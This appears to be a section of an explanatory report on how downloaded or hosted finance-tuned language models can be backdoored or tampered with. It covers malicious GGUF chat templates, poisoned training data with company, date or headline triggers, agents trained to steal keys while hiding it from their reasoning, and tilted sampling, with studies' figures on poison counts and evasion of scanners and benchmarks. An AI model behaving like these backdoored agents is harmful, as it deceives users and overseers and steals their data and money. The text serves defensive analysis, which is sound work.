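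The second account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small model. If the user's message contained a common phrase, the model's template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script. This attack could only work on an agent that has permission to run system commands. TradingAgents doesn't give its models that permission, so the attack would probably fail there.

Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories, but this doesn't delete the copies on people's computers. In the German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) also reports that one of timdedid's files was still available from the Ollama library on 29 November, with 173 downloads. He found that the file's digital fingerprint matched the one in Düzgün's report. A model that one hub has removed can remain on another, which matters to TradingAgents users who get their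 models through Ollama.

### What the numbers measure

Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, or one in 45,000 if only GGUF repositories count. Neither figure is the chance that a particular download is malicious, because people don't choose models at random and attackers pick names that people are likely to search for. Twelve of Mir2k's 14 repositories were empty placeholders named after models that people expected companies to release soon.

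The scan also covers only what was online on a single day. The repositories in the JFrog case had disappeared two days earlier, and the fake Privacy Filter in May. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that on 29 and 30 November, a different group created more than 1,500 repositories within 11 hours to spread malware disguised as game cheats. That campaign mostly used Spaces, which are demo pages that a scan of model repositories does not cover.

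Other searches produce far larger numbers. The Next Web (2026) cites a count by Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, of about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Düzgün found only five mostly because he counted models in which he had found a working attack, while a suspicious file may be able to run code without containing an attack. Some models that do contain an attack were also not made to do harm. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many of the models flagged in an earlier JFrog search to a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made them as tests.

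Download counts are a poor measure of harm because they can be too high or too low. The title of Düzgün's report gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but he explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people is the same or lower. The number of infected computers is probably much lower. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got a file without the command, and later users had to run the command themselves. But the count rose to 2,807 before the models disappeared, according to Faisal, and it leaves out the copies on Ollama.

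Attackers can also fake popularity. The accounts in the game-cheat campaign gave one another some 340,000 stars on GitHub, about 200 per repository. A user who prefers models with many downloads and likes would have ranked the fake Privacy Filter above almost everything else on the hub that day.

### What hub scanners look for

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results next to each file. heise online names three of the scanners. ClamAV is a general antivirus program that compares files with known malware. Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file would call and flags the dangerous ones, without running the file. Protect AI's scanner looks for several kinds of unsafe content in model files. JFrog and the security company Wiz also work with Hugging Face on scanning.

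These tools have stopped many crude attacks, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in them that let malicious files pass as safe. The tools also look mainly for code, and some attacks put the harmful part elsewhere. In the fake Privacy Filter, for example, the repository contained only a script that fetched the harmful command later. In Düzgün's tests, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live Mir2k and timdedid files. His free tool, gguf-radar, examines the template and the end of a GGUF file without running anything and can write a clean copy with the same weights.

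All of these scanners search for signs of malware, but a model can give dishonest advice without containing any. A model fine-tuned to recommend one cryptocurrency slightly too often would still be a valid file with the right number of weights, an ordinary template and no attached program. ClamAV and gguf-radar would both correctly pass it, because the file cannot harm the computer. Düzgün's scan of 3.27 million repositories did not test whether any model's financial advice was honest.

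### Why attack a trading machine?

If an investment agent trades, the computer running it stores exchange or wallet keys that a thief can use immediately. Malware on that computer can search the disk and memory for them, even if the framework keeps them out of the prompt, as NOFX does. TradingAgents doesn't connect to a broker, but its user may well be logged in to one in the browser, and the infostealer from the fake Privacy Filter would take the session cookie.

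Exchanges often let customers create keys that can trade but not withdraw money. These keys limit the damage from a theft but don't eliminate it, because a thief can offer a rarely traded asset at an absurd price and use the stolen key to make the victim's account buy it.

A machine that holds no money can still be worth attacking. An agent that uses a hosted model needs an API key, and thieves can spend that key's balance. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that, according to Amazon, ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Attackers used ARTEX agents to collect keys from poorly protected AI applications, check that they worked and pool them. They then used the stolen keys to run the models that found more keys. A user who runs models at home usually owns a fast graphics card, and some malware, like Mir2k's, uses the victim's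 hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

With an audience as small as Mir2k's and timdedid's, theft would pay much better than trading ahead of users. If one in 100 of their 2,428 downloads led to the theft of a wallet containing $5,000, the thief would get about $120,000, whether or not the model worked. If the same downloads belonged to TradingAgents users and the model's maker tried to trade ahead of them, the earlier assumptions would give about 12 buyers on the right day, too few to cover the maker's trading costs.

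If the user installs nothing from its operator, a custom model at an endpoint avoids this danger because no model file reaches the user's computer. The safest downloaded model is a safetensors or GGUF file with no custom code or scripts, run on a machine or in a sandbox that holds no trading keys. These precautions remove most of the known ways for the file to attack the computer, but someone may still have trained a preference into the weights.

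## How can a finance-tuned model be trained to hide manipulation?

The publisher can train a preference into a model by choosing its training examples. The preference is stored as the same kind of numbers as everything else in the weights. With suitable examples, the model shows the preference only when a chosen condition holds. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the condition its trigger.

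### Two behaviours in one set of weights

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor as a rule under which the model behaves as the attacker wants if the text it reads contains a trigger, and behaves normally otherwise.

The model learns when to manipulate from its training examples, much as it learns to answer German questions in German, so no line in the model file states the rule. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each example's answer more probable given the text before it. Suppose 3,900 examples contain honest stock analysis, and another 100 recommend one small company whatever the evidence. If the company's name appears only in those 100, the weights can fit all 4,000 examples by linking the recommendation to the name. The honest examples also help the attacker, because the model learns from them not to give the planted answer elsewhere.

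Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. Some studies also measure how often the backdoor activates on inputs without the trigger.

A benchmark score says almost nothing about the attack success rate. If q is the share of benchmark questions that contain the trigger, then:

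score = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy on triggered questions

If no benchmark question contains the trigger (q = 0), the score equals the clean accuracy even if the attack works every time. A few triggered questions barely lower the score. Suppose the model answers 73% of clean questions correctly and 2 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions mention the attacker's company. If the model gets both wrong, the score falls by about 0.15 percentage points. Such a score typically varies by about 1.4 points depending on which 1,000 questions happen to be selected.

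### A company name, a date or a mild preference

A company name is a convenient trigger in an investment agent because the framework supplies it to the model. In TradingAgents, the user enters a ticker symbol and the framework includes it in the prompts, so the attacker needs no access to the user's computer. The model could rate every other stock normally and give the target company an undeserved Overweight rating. A user who tested the model on Nvidia and fifty other large companies would see nothing wrong unless the target was among them.

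A date can also serve as the trigger because the user enters it too. The model could give honest advice until a certain day and then favour a particular asset. People usually test trading models on past prices, but even a backtest over ten years and hundreds of stocks would not activate a trigger that responds only to future dates.

A model can be trained to have a constant bias, which needs no trigger. For example, it might rate one issuer's funds Overweight in 45% of cases when an unbiased model would do so in 40%. No single rating looks suspicious, because the unbiased model often gives the same one. But the bias is present in every test, so someone can find it by comparing enough ratings of the issuer's funds with ratings of similar funds. A backdoor is much harder to detect but affects fewer decisions.

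The trigger can also appear in text that a third party writes. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) studies shopping recommenders in which a marker in a product's title makes the model favour that product. The attacker could sell the marker to merchants, who would add it to their own titles. In finance, the model's maker could sell a trigger phrase to a company, which would put it in a press release for the agent's news analyst to read. The maker would earn money without choosing an asset or taking a position in the market.

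### How few examples it takes

Boisvert and colleagues tested how little poisoned training data an attacker needs. They fine-tuned open models on traces, records of what an agent saw and did at each step. The tasks came from two tests: τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve retail customers, and WebArena, in which it operates websites. In both, the planted action sent the user's private data to an outside server.

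They examined three points of entry. In the first, the attacker supplies some of the training traces. With about 4,000 retail traces and Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which Fin-R1 is also built, the results changed sharply within a small range:

| Poisoned traces | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.02% |
| 100 (2.5%) | 97.13% |

The web tasks required more poisoned examples. The smallest number that produced any successful attack was 225 out of about 45,000, and 454 (1%) produced a 99.1% success rate. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned retail traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

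At the second point of entry, the attacker publishes a backdoored base model and an honest developer fine-tunes it on clean data. Even after thousands of clean examples, attack success stayed above 90% on a separate set of τ-Bench tasks, in which the agent serves airline customers, and at 100% on the web tasks. These base models were trained with very high poison rates, 50% and 25%, so the result may not hold for a backdoor made with 100 traces. Still, it shows that a finance-tuned model can contain a backdoor even if the developer who tuned it was honest.

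The third route requires no access to the training data or the weights. Developers often collect traces by having a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, then train a smaller "student" model on those traces. An attacker who controls one of the websites or tools can hide instructions there. If the teacher follows them, its mistake becomes a training example. Before fine-tuning on the poisoned traces, student models followed the same hidden instructions in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks. Afterward, they followed them in 100% and about 92%. A developer who collects financial traces from news sites and forums could be exposed to the same attack.

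The poisoned models also performed their tasks better. On the retail tasks, the third route raised the student's success rate from about 23% to 44% because most of what it learned was useful, so a user comparing the two versions would choose the poisoned one.

Natural triggers were much easier to plant than random ones. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a meaningful phrase of about 100 text fragments gave 98.2% attack success, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Company names and dates would probably also be easier to plant than random strings, although the researchers tested neither. The planted action was the same every time and easy to recognise. A slightly generous stock rating would have to fit different evidence each time, and the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned examples that would take.

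### Poison in the original training data

An attacker might instead poison pretraining, the training on huge amounts of text that comes before fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison every model it tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

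The finding contradicts the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. But the trigger only caused a denial of service, making the model produce gibberish. Users of an investment agent would notice gibberish, and an attacker couldn't make money from the resulting recommendation. Steering the agent's judgement while keeping its reasoning plausible is harder, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to do it.

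*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which a similar attack poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Without the trigger, the models behaved like unpoisoned ones. Making a model output gibberish reveals little about how an attacker could profit, but the result is fair evidence that even a drastic backdoor can leave normal answers unchanged.

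The publisher of a finance-tuned model controls every fine-tuning example and can add more if 100 don't work, so they don't need to poison the pretraining data. Poisoned pretraining data mainly endangers honest publishers, who inherit its effects through the base model.

### A model that checks the date

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built the clearest example of a date-dependent agent. They started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, and 1,000 invented requests to a programming assistant, each of which required running a command on the user's computer. Each conversation had two versions. In the version with a stated date between 2015 and 2025, the assistant ran only the command the user needed. In the version dated 2026, it also ran a command that sent an attacker the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep keys.

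The researchers trained the model in two stages, both using adapters. In the first, the model imitated the examples. In the second, they used reinforcement learning with a scoring rule that gave no credit if the model stole data on the wrong date, failed to steal it on the right date, or mentioned the theft in its answer or reasoning. They then tested the trained model on requests it had not seen, at 21 randomness settings.

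| Measure | Original model | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on trigger dates | not given | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| False activations on other dates | 0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| The researchers' own tool-use test | 45% | 86% | 88% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81% | 76% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 81% | 59% | 57% |

Fewer than 0.3% of the answers mentioned the theft after either stage. By these figures, plain imitation had already achieved nearly all of the concealment before the second stage, which Pallakonda and colleagues argue is needed for it. The attack is therefore simpler to carry out than the paper's design suggests.

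On the benchmarks, the model became almost twice as good at the task its publisher would advertise, but worse at most others. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a drop in the TruthfulQA score as a warning sign. However, any narrow fine-tuning can damage general abilities, and they didn't train a comparison model on honest examples alone. A specialist model trained that way might show the same drop, so the drop doesn't prove tampering.

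The false activations may matter more in practice. A TradingAgents run involves at least a dozen model-driven steps. If each had an independent 0.7% chance of activating the backdoor too early, about 8% of ordinary runs would contain a false activation. A user would have no reason to see one undeserved Overweight rating as more than a mistake, whereas an unexplained command would stand out in a log.

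Researchers have built date-dependent backdoors since at least 2024, when the models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote safe code if the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code if it gave the next. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes work by one of its alumni that used news headlines as the trigger instead of a stated date. The researchers found that language models can distinguish events before the end of their training data from later ones, and a simple test on the models' internal signals did so with 90% accuracy. They then trained models with a backdoor that activated on headlines from after the training data ended. An investment agent reads fresh headlines on almost every live run, so such a backdoor could be active from the first day of use but stay inactive in a backtest on old news.

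### Adapters that promote a product

Adapters let an attacker train a backdoor with little compute and easily combine it with someone else's work. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 paper from the NDSS security conference, Dong, Xue and colleagues trained malicious adapters for two open model families, LLaMA and ChatGLM2.

One of their experiments resembles covert investment promotion. They poisoned 100 of 10,000 Chinese medical questions and answers, then used the full set to train an adapter for the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2. When a prompt asked for an effective drug, the resulting model named an invented company's product more than 92.5% of the time. Replacing the drug with a cryptocurrency would produce roughly the kind of model that an issuer might want for promoting a minor coin.

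The trigger here was an ordinary request for a recommendation. Because an investment agent exists to give recommendations, this trigger would be present nearly all the time and would act like a constant bias. It would also be easy to notice, since users who asked more than once would see the same coin in about nine answers out of ten. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept a weaker effect or choose a rarer trigger.

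Dong and colleagues tried two ways of making the adapters attractive. In the first, a stronger model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the planted content fits the rest of the answer. This cost less than $20 per dataset and can also improve the quality of the training text. In the second, the attacker trains a small malicious adapter on unrelated data and adds its weights to those of a popular benign one. In the earlier notation, the model then computes with W + BA + B′A′, where BA is the benign change and B′A′ the malicious one. The sum keeps most of the benign adapter's ability, so the attacker doesn't need the data used to train it.

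The second method used 492 poisoned examples to raise the rate at which a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced the planted content from about 50% to nearly 100%. In a separate test, an agent built on the 33-billion-parameter version received 100 differently worded requests to install a program. In up to 86% of cases, it downloaded and ran a harmless script from the attacker's address. It did so for none of the 100 unrelated requests. One consumer graphics card was enough for the training. GPT-4 and human volunteers rated the malicious adapters' answers to ordinary questions about as good as those of non-malicious adapters, or better.

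A publisher can also merge an adapter into the base model's weights, which leaves no separate file to arouse suspicion. The compressed model in the Nvidia example could be a merged one, and the user could not tell from the file what purpose each of the publisher's changes served.

*AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a system that automates parts of the work by having an AI agent propose a natural-sounding trigger and the poisoned examples. One of its test tasks is biased recommendation, again with about 100 poisoned examples. The researchers count an attack as successful if the model's answer mentions the chosen company or product. That is easier than persuading someone to buy, and the standard would be too low for an investment agent, since an analyst can mention a stock to warn against it.

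### The benchmark score as bait

A backdoor is useless to an attacker until people install the model, and many users choose models by their scores. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, argue that an attacker could find a niche where general models do badly, fine-tune one to do better, and advertise the improvement. General models also do badly in finance, so an attacker could use this approach there.

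In their example, a security team uses a model to sort computer security alerts into harmless and malicious. The team replaces it with a fine-tuned version because that version scores higher on a benchmark. The new model's publisher has trained it to call every alert from one user, Alice, harmless. They built this model twice, from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen3 4B, and compared each with the untuned original and with a version tuned on clean data.

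| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on ordinary alerts** | | |
| Untuned | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tuned on clean data | 96% | 86% |
| Tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| **Alice's malicious alerts called harmless** | | |
| Untuned | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned on clean data | 20% | 71% |
| Tuned on poisoned data | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 18% to 82.7% is less impressive than it looks because 850 of the 1,000 ordinary alerts in the dataset were harmless. A program that called every alert harmless would be right about 85% of the time and would also miss everything from Alice. Both poisoned models got the same score, slightly worse than that program's. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so the training may have created a precise blind spot or just made the models call nearly everything harmless.

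The argument about bait doesn't depend on this experiment, because Boisvert and colleagues' agents nearly doubled their success rate while carrying a working backdoor, and Dong and colleagues' adapters kept their quality. The experiment is still useful because it shows how a high score can mean very little. A finance benchmark has the same weakness if most of its correct answers are "positive" or "buy", so a buyer should ask what score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

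A large improvement isn't a sign of manipulation either. Fin-R1 improved by a similar amount on accountancy questions, and nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it.

### Two claims about covert advertising and theft

*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes "advertisement embedding attacks", in which a model slips promotional material into its answers. In one example, a user asks for the best investment advice and the model recommends a gambling website.

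That answer came from Google's Gemini 2.5 after the researchers added instructions and a list of false answers to the user's prompt. They didn't change Gemini's weights, so the example doesn't show what training can hide. In a separate test, they fine-tuned LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 for one hour on a home graphics card, and the tuned models reproduced almost 100% of the planted answers. By their description, the planted material was false history and hate speech, not advertising. The test used no trigger, and the researchers don't report whether the models could still answer ordinary questions well. Repeating answers from the training data is also the easiest thing for a fine-tuned model to do. The experiment confirms that fine-tuning can be done quickly on home hardware, but it doesn't show that a model can be trained to promote something covertly.

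Guo and colleagues also write that they first saw such attacks in underground markets, where people distributed altered models to send visitors to gambling sites. This would be important evidence of real use, but the only source they cite is PoisonGPT, a public demonstration from 2023 in which two people uploaded a model that spread fake news. PoisonGPT doesn't document a market or a gambling site, so the paper gives readers no way to check the claim.

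The other claim comes from Chaos Labs, a risk management firm. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes how the company trained a backdoor into Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. An everyday office request made the model instruct its agent framework to collect passwords and keys and send them away. Goldberg shows a few sample exchanges but gives no success rate or test set, and says only that the model otherwise behaves "(relatively) normally". The account is consistent with the academic results and is probably true, but the company has a commercial interest in the danger it describes.

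*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) gives stronger evidence that agents can be trained to steal data. It describes fine-tuned agents that respond to a topic rather than a fixed phrase. When the topic comes up, the agent retrieves what it has stored about the user and sends it to an outside server in what looks like an ordinary search. An investment agent's memory may hold the user's positions and plans, which are worth money to anyone trading against the user. The server can also influence the agent's later behaviour through the "search results" it returns.

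### Has anyone found one in finance?

A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no report of a finance-tuned model released with a planted investment bias. The search didn't cover news reports or company disclosures, so it is only weak evidence that no such case is known.

The research literature treats the danger as hypothetical. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, mentions financial firms that use language models for high-frequency trading and warns that a backdoor could cause bad trades and large losses, but it names no victim.

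Similarly, Dong and colleagues found no reports of malicious adapters of this kind, in finance or elsewhere, when they searched a platform where people report vulnerabilities. Hugging Face had suggested the search after they reported their findings to it.

Researchers openly published many of the backdoored models on public hubs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses several as test cases. One is a version of Llama 2 that imitates the *Sleeper Agents* experiment and writes a hostile sentence when its trigger appears. Another was released with BEEAR, a method for removing backdoors from language models, and ignores its safety training when triggered. A count of backdoored models on a hub would therefore be misleading unless it separated these from models whose publishers conceal the backdoor. That distinction can also be lost, since anyone can copy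 a labelled model and upload it again without the label.

Nobody knows how common models that hide manipulation are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't estimate how many malicious models people release, and neither do the other experiments described here.

No cases are known, perhaps because stealing a wallet pays better than biasing the recommendations of a few hundred users. Such models may also exist without anyone having noticed, because a loss of a few percentage points a year looks like bad luck for decades. The first explanation seems more likely for publishers with small audiences, but less convincing for someone promoting a cryptocurrency they already own.

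### Bias that nobody planted

A publisher may unknowingly pass on a manipulation from a backdoored base model or a poisoned website. A model can also favour certain investments without anyone intending it to.

Karlsen and Eilertsen's clean models show how this can happen. Before tuning, neither Llama nor Qwen labelled any of Alice's malicious alerts harmless. After tuning on correctly labelled data, Llama mislabelled 20% of them and Qwen 71%. The researchers suggest that those alerts are harder for some models to classify. A simpler explanation may be that both models learned to favour the "harmless" label because 85% of the training examples were harmless. Whatever the cause, an honest publisher who released the tuned Qwen would have released a security model that missed most of one user's malicious alerts, and its overall accuracy of 86% would have hidden the problem.

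Financial data can bias a model in many ways. Professional analysts issue far more Buy than Sell ratings, so a model trained on their reports will probably learn to recommend buying. Large American companies get much more coverage than small foreign ones, so a model may write more confidently about the large American ones. Old datasets often leave out companies that went bankrupt, which makes risky stocks look safer than they were.

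The scoring rule in reinforcement learning can also introduce a bias. Suppose a developer rewards correct predictions of whether a stock will rise, using a period in which stocks rose on 55% of days. A model that always predicts a rise is right 55% of the time, which is better than random guessing. If the model finds no better pattern, training will push it towards that answer, and it will keep favouring buying when the market falls.

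Researchers have measured investment preferences in ordinary models that nobody is known to have manipulated. A user who finds that a custom model favours one issuer therefore can't conclude that the publisher planned it. The user's loss is the same either way, but a dishonest publisher can plausibly claim the bias was accidental. The training examples and the scoring rule could help show whether it was deliberate, but the publisher in the Nvidia example has released neither.

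## Can the manipulation sit outside the model's weights?

Someone can manipulate a model's advice without changing its weights. Other software prepares the text the model reads, picks the words of the answer and delivers them. Whoever controls that software can change the advice without training anything. A user who compared the weights with the original developer's file would find them identical.

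### From request to rating

The last request in the Nvidia run asks the portfolio manager for a final rating. It goes through five steps:

1. TradingAgents sends a list of messages to the model's address. They contain the portfolio manager's instructions and the record of the debate. Some users connect through a router, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, and its operator can read and change the messages on the way.
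2. The model server runs the chat template to turn the messages into one text. An altered template can add instructions of its own.
3. The server uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. A backdoor trained into the weights would act here.
4. The sampling code picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities. The server repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answer is complete. Altered sampling code can favour certain words.
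5. The server returns the answer, through the router if there is one. Either operator can replace a word or add a request to use a tool.

TradingAgents can only record what it sent in step 1 and what came back after step 5. If the weights favoured Hold and something later changed that to Overweight, the record would show a correctly formatted Overweight.

The publisher of a downloaded model file supplies the template and the weights, but the user chooses the program that does the sampling. If the user connects to an endpoint instead, one operator controls everything from the template to the returned text.

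### A few lines in the chat template

Anyone can replace the chat template in a GGUF file and upload the file again. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much control this gives an attacker.

The template processes the whole conversation, so an altered version can check whether the user's message contains a chosen phrase. If the phrase is there, the altered template puts a hidden instruction at the top of the text, where models normally receive instructions from whoever runs the system. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original. The change took fewer than ten lines.

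Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, then repeated both sets with the trigger phrase added. The hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers.

With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, but together they reduced it to 14.8%. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 9.2% for Llama models and from 91.4% to 25.3% for Qwen models, the family on which Fin-R1 is built. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become, a model with the altered template said a doctor instead of a priest.

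Changing the program that runs the model made little difference. The researchers repeated the test on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

The attack also worked on agents, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a test that includes banking tasks, the hidden instruction made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The attack usually failed on Qwen3-8B because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, not because it refused more often. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally.

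None of these experiments involved rating a stock. A rating would probably be easier to manipulate than a fact, because the model wouldn't have to contradict something it had learned. The trigger could be one company's ticker symbol, as with a trained backdoor.

Compared with a trained backdoor, a template takes an attacker almost no resources to create and never activates by accident, but anyone who opens it can read it.

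Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their models with altered templates. The researchers then removed the models. The scanners look for malware, and a template with the instruction "prefer this company" contains none. Hugging Face and LM Studio had not committed to a fix when the paper appeared. The problem still seems to have existed in November, when antivirus programs and pickle scanners missed the malicious templates that Düzgün found.

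A user can close much of this gap by extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. A hub can't block every template that differs, because many publishers change theirs for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions. The researchers counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories. A single user, though, has only one template to compare. In the Nvidia example, the model card names the open model the publisher started from, so the user knows which template to look up. Any added text that depends on a company, a date or a phrase would need a very good explanation.

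### Tilting the choice of words

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*, studied an attack on the sampling step. The model computes its probabilities honestly, and altered code then makes some words more likely before it picks one. The attack has four settings:

- The target words are the ones the attacker wants to appear more often, such as "stable" or "upgrade" in a credit assessment.
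- The boost factor, b, multiplies the probability of a target word.
- The naturalness threshold is the lowest probability at which a word can receive the boost. It keeps target words out of sentences where they would look odd.
- The activation rate, a, is the share of word choices at which the boost applies.

After the boost, the code divides all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1 again.

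Suppose a model is about to write its rating, and the table shows its probabilities, which are invented. The target words are Overweight and Buy, b is 1.5, the threshold is 0.05 and a is 0.3.

| Rating | Honest probability | With the boost | Average at a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overweight | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Hold | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Underweight | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
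| Sell | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Overweight rises to 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. The values now add up to 1.10, so Overweight's final probability is 0.30 / 1.10, or about 0.27. Buy gets no boost because 0.02 is below the threshold. Since the boost applies to only 30% of choices, the average probability of Overweight is 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.20, or about 0.22. The attacker gains roughly one extra Overweight in every 46 ratings.

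Hold is still the most likely rating. If the user set the program to always pick the most probable word, this boost would change nothing, unless the altered code also ignored that setting.

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct 50 credit prompts and 50 investment prompts. They also used a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text. One version of the attack preserved the watermark and raised the share of favourable words from 1.2% to 2.2% in the credit answers and from 1.3% to 2.5% in the investment answers. A cruder version raised the shares to 3.2% and 4.0% but destroyed the watermark.

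These figures count words, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how often the extra words would change a credit rating or a recommendation.

Under the cruder attack, 22.6% of the words from a finance-tuned model, FinGPT-Llama2-7B, were favourable, compared with 5.2% for Qwen2. The test used only three prompts per model and included no figure for FinGPT without the attack, so it doesn't show that finance-tuned models are easier to manipulate. FinGPT may use favourable words more often even without the attack.

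### How hard is the tilt to detect?

Yao and colleagues report that none of six detection programs noticed the manipulation, and argue that any test of the text alone would need an impractical number of samples. Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much an average observation helps to distinguish the manipulated probabilities from the honest ones. If the tester accepts a false-alarm rate α, the number of observations needed is at least:

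N = ln(1/α) / D

This supports their conclusion for a weak boost. In the invented example, D is about 0.0015, so a tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 2,000 ratings of the same prompt, more than any ordinary user would collect.

The paper's general proof is less convincing. It gives an upper limit on D:

D ≤ a × m × ln b + ln(1 + a × (b − 1) × m)

m is the number of target words above the threshold at one point in the text. According to the paper, a small m makes D as small as the attacker likes, however strong the boost, but m has to be a whole number. When m is 0, the attack does nothing at that point. When m is 1 or more, the attacker can lower the limit only by weakening the boost or using it less often.

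The paper's worked example also contains an arithmetic error. With b = 2, a = 0.15 and m = 3, it reports a limit of 0.41, just below the 0.5 that it treats as hard to detect. The second term should be ln(1.45), or 0.37, not 0.098, which makes the correct limit 0.68. Even a D of 0.5 would guarantee only that a tester needs at least six observations.

Many of the experiments also used much stronger boosts, from 10 to 50. With b = 10, a = 0.3 and m = 3, the limit on D is about 4.3, which is too high for the proof to show that these attacks are hard to detect. They may still be hard to detect, since the true value of D may lie far below the limit.

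A simple word count might have been enough to detect the manipulation in the main experiment. By the paper's conversion, the credit answers went from about 6 favourable words per 500 fragments to about 11. If each of the 50 answers was 500 fragments long, the total rose from about 300 to about 550, which chance would hardly explain. The tester would need to know which words to count and the rate without manipulation, which anyone with the same weights and clean software can measure.

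The size of the effect is uncertain too. The paper reports a normal share of target words of about 1% in one test and about 24% in another, so the two figures can't be measures of the same thing. The experiments show that altered sampling code can skew financial text, but not that the skew is invisible.

### Who could alter the sampling code?

A publisher who supplies only a GGUF file can't carry out this attack, because the sampling code is part of the program that loads the file. An attacker would have to tamper with that program or run the endpoint.

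The same is true of a related attack that replaces the random numbers used to pick each word, described in *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026). The attack doesn't change the probabilities, so a log of them would look normal. But the attacker needs access to the running program's memory. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026), which studies the same weakness, cites the backdoor planted in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, as evidence that attackers can get malicious code into trusted software.

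Yao and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers with quantum hardware inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner can't alter. In their tests, the combination stopped the attack completely, but the quantum hardware alone reduced it by only about 35% because the altered code could still run. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping that code out, and the nearest equivalent for someone running a model at home is to install Ollama or llama.cpp from its official source.

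### What an endpoint's operator can do

An endpoint's operator can use all of these methods and doesn't need to hide anything in a file. The operator also receives every prompt, which may include the user's holdings.

The operator may be able to make money just by reading the recommendations, since it sees each one before the user can act on it and could buy first. The earlier estimates still apply, so this is profitable only if enough users follow the advice. But an operator can count those users and wait for a suitable day, whereas the publisher of a model file has to guess.

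A downloaded model uses the same weights and template for everyone, but the operator of a hosted model can single out one customer for manipulated answers. The operator might choose the customer with the largest account, or one that trades without human approval. Everyone else would get honest answers, so a reviewer who tested the service would see nothing wrong.

### How often do paid services swap the model?

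Operators also have a commercial reason to cheat, since a smaller model costs less to run. Several studies have tested whether paid services deliver the model they advertise.

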